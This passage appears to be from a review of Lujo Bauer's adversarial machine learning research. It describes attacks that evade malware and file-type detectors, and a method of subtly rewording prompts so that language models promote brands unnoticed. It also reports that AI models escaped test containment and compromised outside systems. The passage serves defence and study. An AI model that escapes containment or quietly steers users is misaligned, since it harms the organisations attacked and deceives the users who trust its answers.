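Testing also took a lot of computation, about 17 days of processor time per model in the earlier work. The 2024 paper therefore introduced faster substitutes, such as measuring how smoothly a model's answer changes with its input, or how well it withstands a quick attack. Predictions from these measurements correlated with true robustness at 0.90 or better and could eliminate 50 to 80% of the computation needed to find the most robust model in a pool. They are best used to choose which models to test fully. The researchers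 train the predictor on models they have already attacked, so it may miss a weakness to an attack nobody has tried.

### A guarantee against small edits

Adversarial training offers no guarantee, so a better attack might still defeat it. RS-Del, which Bauer and Lucas developed with researchers at the University of Melbourne, provides a guarantee for small changes. It measures a change by edit distance, the smallest number of byte insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one file into the other. This avoids the problem of the shifted stroke, where moving a white line by one pixel changed 40 pixels. Inserting one byte at the start of a file shifts everything after it, but the edit distance is only 1.

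To classify a program, RS-Del first deletes each byte at random with a high probability, for example 99.5%, which shrinks a program of 250,000 bytes to about 1,250. A version of MalConv trained on such fragments then classifies what remains. RS-Del repeats this 1,000 times with different random deletions and takes the majority classification. Together, the 1,000 shortened copies include nearly every byte of the file.

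The guarantee follows from counting votes. Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes. In some copies the random deletions remove all r of them, and such a copy looks exactly like one made from the original program. This happens in a share pʳ of the copies, and the attacker can influence only the rest. If a share μ of the original program's copies received the verdict "malicious", then after the attack the share is still at least

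$$\mu - 1 + p^{\,r}$$

The term μ − 1 allows for the worst case, in which all the copies that were already misclassified are among those the attack didn't affect. The majority verdict stands as long as the total is above one half. With p = 0.995 and r = 128, pʳ is about 0.526, so if 98% of the original copies were classified as malicious, at least 50.6% still are. Huang and colleagues prove that replacing bytes is the attacker's best option, so the same limit covers insertions and deletions. They can't check every possible set of deletions, so they estimate μ cautiously from another 4,000 copies, and the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

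RS-Del achieved a certified accuracy of 91% at an edit distance of 128 bytes, meaning that for 91% of the test programs the verdict was correct and no change of up to 128 bytes could alter it. Accuracy on unaltered programs fell only from 98.9% to 96.5%, though with a looser false-alarm limit of 0.5%. The results were weaker on VTFeed, where accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9% even for a typical guarantee of 68 bytes.

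128 bytes is very little, since even 137 bytes, the typical guarantee in the better experiment, was only about 0.06% of the file. Two published attacks that alter only a program's header stay within the limit, with typical changes of 17 and 58 bytes, but they almost never worked even against the undefended model. The group's own code-moving attack typically changes about 17,000 bytes, and an attack that appends material from harmless programs changes about 2 million.

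Still, the number has some practical meaning. Many companies use hand-written rules that search files for telltale byte sequences, and in a sample that Huang and colleagues checked, fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches. Changes small enough to fall within RS-Del's guarantee could therefore evade many of these rules. A defender can also strengthen the guarantee for malware by weakening it for harmless programs, which attackers have little reason to make look malicious. By changing the threshold for the vote, the researchers raised the typical guarantee for malware from 137 to 578 bytes without detecting less malware, while the guarantee for harmless programs fell to 10 bytes.

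Beyond the guaranteed distance, the results are mixed. With a lower deletion rate, RS-Del reduced the success rate of the code-moving attack on VTFeed from 94% to 75%. The success rate of appending harmless material fell from 99% to 54% on one dataset but rose from 76% to 100% on VTFeed. Voting also took the researchers' unoptimised program about nine seconds for a 1 MB file, which is a long time for a service that scans billions of emails.

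### When many detectors work together

All of these experiments attack or defend a single classifier, but commercial products combine several detectors, so an attacker who fools MalConv may still be caught by a signature check or a sandbox. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge this in *Malware Makeover*, but reply that the attacker still has to get past static analysis, and that some products on ordinary computers rely mainly on it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that there are very few known cases of real attackers using gradient-based methods to do harm, usually because easier methods work.

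But their study of Gmail, which did not involve Bauer's group, shows that combining detectors can itself create a weakness. Running every scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify each file's type and help send it to the right specialist scanner. If Magika gets the type wrong, the scanner that would have detected the malware may never scan the file. Magika can now identify more than 200 file types, according to *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification* (2026), and Google also uses it in Drive.

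Nasr and colleagues found that changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify files in 90% of cases, across seven common formats, without breaking the files. With Gmail's permission, they then sent a malicious PDF to another of their own accounts, and Gmail delivered it. This is strong evidence that the weakness was real, but it doesn't mean that 90% of malware could get through. The delivery was a proof of concept with one file, which popular antivirus scanners already failed to detect, and the researchers had to prepare it so that Gmail's other checks wouldn't block or redirect it. They also had an unusual advantage, because Google had published the model that Gmail was using.

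The researchers developed a defence that Google has deployed in Gmail. Against the new model, even an attacker with large resources needs to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Part of this improvement comes from secrecy, since the attacker no longer has the exact model and must build attacks using imitations. But secrecy alone wasn't enough. When the researchers only retrained Magika and kept the new version private, a ten-byte attack built on one imitation still worked 35% of the time, and attacks built on many imitations worked almost as well as attacks built on the real model.

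Nasr and colleagues aimed only to make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system. Bauer and his coauthors had taken a similar position in *Malware Makeover*, recommending the use of several detection methods together, including some that don't rely on machine learning.

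## What Bauer and his co-authors say about robustness in practice

At the end of the 2016 eyeglasses paper, Sharif, Bauer and their two co-authors wrote that machine learning gives attackers more ways into a system, so people should advocate integrating only algorithms "that are robust against evasion". Almost nothing available then met that standard. By their own account, existing defences either failed to prevent adversarial examples or had only been tried on simple tasks and outdated networks. They suggested developing programs that judge images more as people do, by their attributes instead of the intensity of their pixels. Taken literally, the advice to use only robust algorithms would have ruled out neural networks for nearly every task where someone has a reason to fool them. Bauer and his later co-authors have been less absolute.

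### Curiosity, benefit or threat

In his 2019 summer-school lecture "Adversarial Machine Learning: Curiosity, Benefit, or Threat?" Bauer showed a barely altered picture of a lion that a network labels as a pelican, and asked whether this was an attack. He thought the word "attack" may not mean much until someone specifies the context, including what the attacker can change and whether an observer would notice.

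His slides come closest to answering the question in his title with "threat", though he gave no one-word answer. He concluded that real attacks exist even under practical constraints, and he expected the same principles to apply to malware and spam detection.

He was more doubtful that the glasses could protect someone from mass surveillance at a political protest. His "unhappy speculation" was "individually, probably not". If the glasses fool the system in 90% of video frames, he put the success rate at 100% for someone logging on to another person's laptop and 0% for a protester. If frames were independent, a protester's chance of going unrecognised in 50 frames, or about two seconds of video, would be 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. Neighbouring frames are alike, so her real chance over two seconds is better, but a march lasts much longer.

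### Attackers who would accept any of several outcomes

Two later papers turn this concern with context into ways to measure robustness. *Group-based Robustness* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) starts from the two scores that researchers usually report. Untargeted robustness is how often a model withstands attempts to cause any mistake, and targeted robustness is how often it withstands attempts to cause one particular mistake. Many attackers want something in between. For example, a student who wants to see the gradebook could impersonate any teacher, but impersonating another student would not help.

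Systems with the same targeted robustness can differ widely in how often an attacker gets in. Suppose a camera controls a door that only ten people may open, and someone else tries to pass as one of them. For each of the ten, her attack works on 10% of her photographs, so the door's targeted robustness is 90%. If the attack works on the same photographs for all ten people, she gets in with 10% of them. If the ten chances are independent, she gets in with 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the attack works on a different tenth of the photographs for each person, she gets in with all of them.

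The untargeted score can instead make the system look less secure than it is. If the camera always mistakes her for another barred person, its untargeted robustness is zero, but she still can't get in.

For a case like this, group-based robustness is

$$1-P\Big(\bigcup_{t\in T}A_t\Big)$$

where T is the set of authorised people and A_t is the event that the attack makes the system recognise her as person t. The full definition also covers goals that need several mistakes at once, such as a bank vault that opens only when the camera recognises three different members of staff.

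Measuring this by brute force means running ten attacks on every photograph. Lin and colleagues found a cheaper way, which is to run one attack that lowers

$$\sum_{i\notin T}\max\big(0,\;Z_i-\max_{t\in T}Z_t\big)$$

Here Z_i is the score the model gives person i (the formula omits a tiny constant that prevents ties). If the highest-scoring authorised person scores 4 and two barred people score 5 and 3, the sum is 1 + 0 = 1. The sum reaches zero when no barred person scores higher than the highest-scoring authorised person. At each step, the attack targets whichever authorised person currently scores highest. It succeeded nearly as often as trying every target in turn, while reducing computation by a factor of up to the number of targets. It also succeeded up to 15 times as often as an attack on one random target.

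To test whether group-based robustness adds information to the usual scores, the team trained 1,200 traffic-sign recognisers, 100 for each of twelve combinations of network design and norm. The hypothetical attacker wanted a speed sign to be misread as an order to stop or as a limit no more than half the real one. Within each combination, the correlation between group-based robustness and each of the usual scores was weak at best, between −0.4 and 0.4. But the 100 models in a combination differed only in their random starting weights, so their usual scores varied little, and a narrow range tends to lower correlations. The usual scores may therefore be a better guide for a buyer comparing very different models.

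In the same paper, Bauer and his co-authors trained a network to recognise 60 people, using a defence that other researchers had designed for physical attacks. In digital tests, the network withstood the eyeglass attack only 45% of the time, though this was better than the 9% for an undefended network. Adapting the training to the attacker's actual goal made the system up to 3.52 times as robust by the group-based measure, with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs.

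This precision requires a defender to specify in advance who the attackers are and what they want. On a single face-recognition model, the score varied widely with the choice of groups, so a vendor can't accurately summarize a model's robustness with one number. The adapted training is also designed to defend against the chosen goal rather than improve the usual scores, so it may help less if the defender has guessed the goal wrongly.

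### Defences that depend on chance

Some defences add random noise to an input before classifying it, in the hope that attackers can't plan for unpredictable noise. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that this helps an attacker who can try again. The attacker sends the same input each time and needs to know only whether it worked. They call this the Nag Factor, after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

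If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − 0.95ᴺ, which is 64% for 20 attempts and over 99% for 100. If the defender instead picks the random noise once and reuses it, the attacker's input still has a 5% chance of fooling the system, but an input that fails once will fail every time. The defender loses this advantage if the attacker can vary the input, since 20 different pairs of glasses give her 20 chances against a fixed system too.

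It is Bauer's protest arithmetic again, with the defender now in the protester's position.

An attacker might learn fixed noise and plan around it, so the group compared fixed and random noise in three published defences, using small photographs and an attacker with full knowledge of the model. For randomised smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once they combined about five noisy copies, far fewer than the 100 in the original design. The second defence behaved almost identically in both versions. The third, DiffPure, uses an image generator to clean the noise away. It classified 88% of attacked images correctly with random noise, but only 67% with one fixed noise pattern.

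Lucas and colleagues stress that most of the robustness remained, but the error rate rose from 12% to 33%, which is hard to reconcile with their general claim that removing randomness does not weaken a sound defence. Cycling through three fixed patterns restored the full 88% robustness. This may be the better design, because it gives a persistent attacker only three different answers to draw from.

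Their case about testing is stronger. If a model always gives the same answer for the same input, an evaluator can try every change in a small subset of the possible changes and compare the result with an ordinary attack, which follows the model's gradients (the directions in which its error grows fastest). The group did this for k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that other researchers had already broken, and found that it made the model's mistakes harder to find without removing them. One run of the ordinary attack found 63% of the images known to be vulnerable, while the exhaustive search found 95%. On an undefended model, the figures were 92% and 98%.

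The paper advises avoiding randomness where possible, and otherwise testing a fixed version as well. This advice is in tension with RS-Del, a malware defence from the same year that relies on random deletions. The paper does allow for such cases, because mathematical guarantees like RS-Del's depend on fresh randomness, and randomness also helps against attackers who must query a model to learn about it. RS-Del also takes a vote over 1,000 copies, so chance rarely affects the result unless the vote is close. If each copy has a 55% chance of being classified as malicious, the majority is wrong less than once in a thousand votes. At 51%, it is wrong about one time in four, so an attacker who kept trying would soon succeed.

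### When the person is the one misled

In the experiments described so far, the attacker fools a machine and the people present are bystanders. In *LLM Whisperer*, Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (2024) studied a case where the victim is the person using the machine. People often take ready-made chatbot prompts from websites or from the chatbot's own suggestions. The group found that slightly rewording a prompt can make a language model more likely to mention a particular brand, country or political party.

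The largest increase was 78 percentage points, but the average across six small open models was between 0.3 and 2 points, for names that the models already mentioned in up to half of their answers. Someone who can choose among many prompts will use the ones that work best.

To find out whether people notice, the group recruited 845 Americans and asked them to imagine shopping with a chatbot's help. Each participant saw one prompt, either original or altered, and one answer to it. The prompts came from six pairs that were among those with the largest effects.

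| Product | Would pick the promoted brand: original prompt | Altered prompt | Noticed the brand among the recommendations: original prompt | Altered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 25% | 57% | 34% | 80% |
| Internet provider | 24% | 39% | 46% | 78% |
| Parcel delivery | 11% | 41% | 23% | 59% |
| Games console | 0% | 11% | 18% | 65% |
| Investment platform | 14% | 40% | 38% | 58% |
| Laptop | 5% | 7% | 61% | 74% |

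The differences in picking were statistically significant for four products, and the differences in noticing were significant for all but the laptop. Participants also rated the prompts and answers on matters such as clarity, bias and whether anything stood out. In 42 of 48 comparisons, the ratings for the original and altered versions were statistically equivalent, which is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference. In three of the other six, participants preferred the altered version.

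This study is the most direct test of inconspicuousness in any of Bauer's attack papers, because participants judged what a victim would see. It covers only shopping. The group left out political questions to avoid harming participants, so the effect on political opinions is unknown.

Lin and colleagues suggest labels, warnings about prompts from untrusted sources, and regular audits of the services that supply prompts. They also think regulators may have to enforce robustness requirements because companies have deployed these models so quickly. They call guaranteed robustness "an elusive target" and consider frequent testing essential in its absence. Bauer's 2016 co-authors had wanted only robust algorithms to be integrated.

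In *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) examined the challenges of adoption as the systems' operators see them. They suggest, among other things, demonstrating a model's transparency through interactive pilot projects.

### The 2026 open letter

In October 2026 Bauer was one of 420 scientists who signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). His signature shows that he agrees with the letter, but not that he helped write it. The letter responds to disclosures that AI models had escaped poorly isolated test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Some people see these incidents as failures of alignment, meaning that the models did not behave as intended, and others see them as failures of ordinary security practice. The signatories want more work on both alignment and security.

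Bauer and his co-authors ask organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks to adopt strong containment immediately and keep those models off the internet by default. They also want an international body to set standards for alignment and for containment that permits more outside access. Organisations would have to report containment failures to this body, which would keep a record of them. The reports would eventually become public.

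This danger differs from the one in Bauer's papers because the model itself does the damage, without anyone fooling it. But the remedy resembles his group's advice to combine several kinds of malware detection. The signatories acknowledge that scientists still have limited ability to predict what a model will do, and that deciding how much freedom to allow it is a significant challenge. Disconnecting a model avoids that decision only if the model can do its work offline.

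### Do real attackers work this way?

Giovanni Apruzzese, who signed the same letter, is a leading critic of the kind of research Bauer does. In "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", he and his colleagues argue that actual attackers use simpler methods than the optimisation techniques researchers study. The phishing pages NIST describes, which use cropped and blurred images, are consistent with this.

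Some evidence from Bauer's group fits it too. Before designing glasses to fool the commercial service Face++, Sharif and colleagues tried randomly coloured ones, and several photographs evaded recognition immediately. In the malware tests, random rewriting alone lowered detections by commercial antivirus products. An attacker who gets that far without knowing anything about the model may see no reason to attempt a more difficult attack.

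Bauer's work addresses part of the criticism. His group has insisted since 2016 that an attack must be feasible outside the computer, and the persistent attacker in the randomness paper doesn't compute anything. Lin and colleagues estimated that altering a prompt costs an attacker at most about 1.2 cents, while showing someone a single advertisement costs 0.4 to 1 cent, so a few extra mentions of a brand would cover the expense. That is a good reason to expect such attacks, but it isn't evidence that anyone has carried them out. Most of the group's other results assume an attacker with full knowledge of the model. They show what such an attacker could do, but not how often real attackers have that knowledge or use it.

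Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who wrote the randomness paper with Bauer, also co-wrote *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its four authors say that after a decade of research, even the "toy" problem of resisting small, norm-limited changes remains largely unsolved. They say language models are harder still, because nobody can define a "harmful" answer precisely, attackers can type anything, and companies change their models without notice. They warn that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress.

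Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for such research, exposing real vulnerabilities and advancing scientific understanding, and they want each paper to say which one it serves. Bauer's demand for a context fits the first reason. For the second, Rando and colleagues defend norm limits as a necessary but not sufficient test of real robustness. This conflicts with Bauer's position, because his group had shown that some limits in use allow changes to an image that should change a good classifier's answer.

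The malware research is fair evidence against the general pessimism. Its goal is precise, because the altered program must still run, and the defences improved greatly against known attacks. *LLM Whisperer* also avoids several of the problems that Rando and colleagues describe. The researchers used open models that others can test again, counted whether a name appeared, and asked people, not another language model, whether anything seemed wrong. But the group has not yet shown progress against the new weakness it found in language models. The researchers tested none of the defences they propose, and they say that existing measures of bias don't capture the kind they found.
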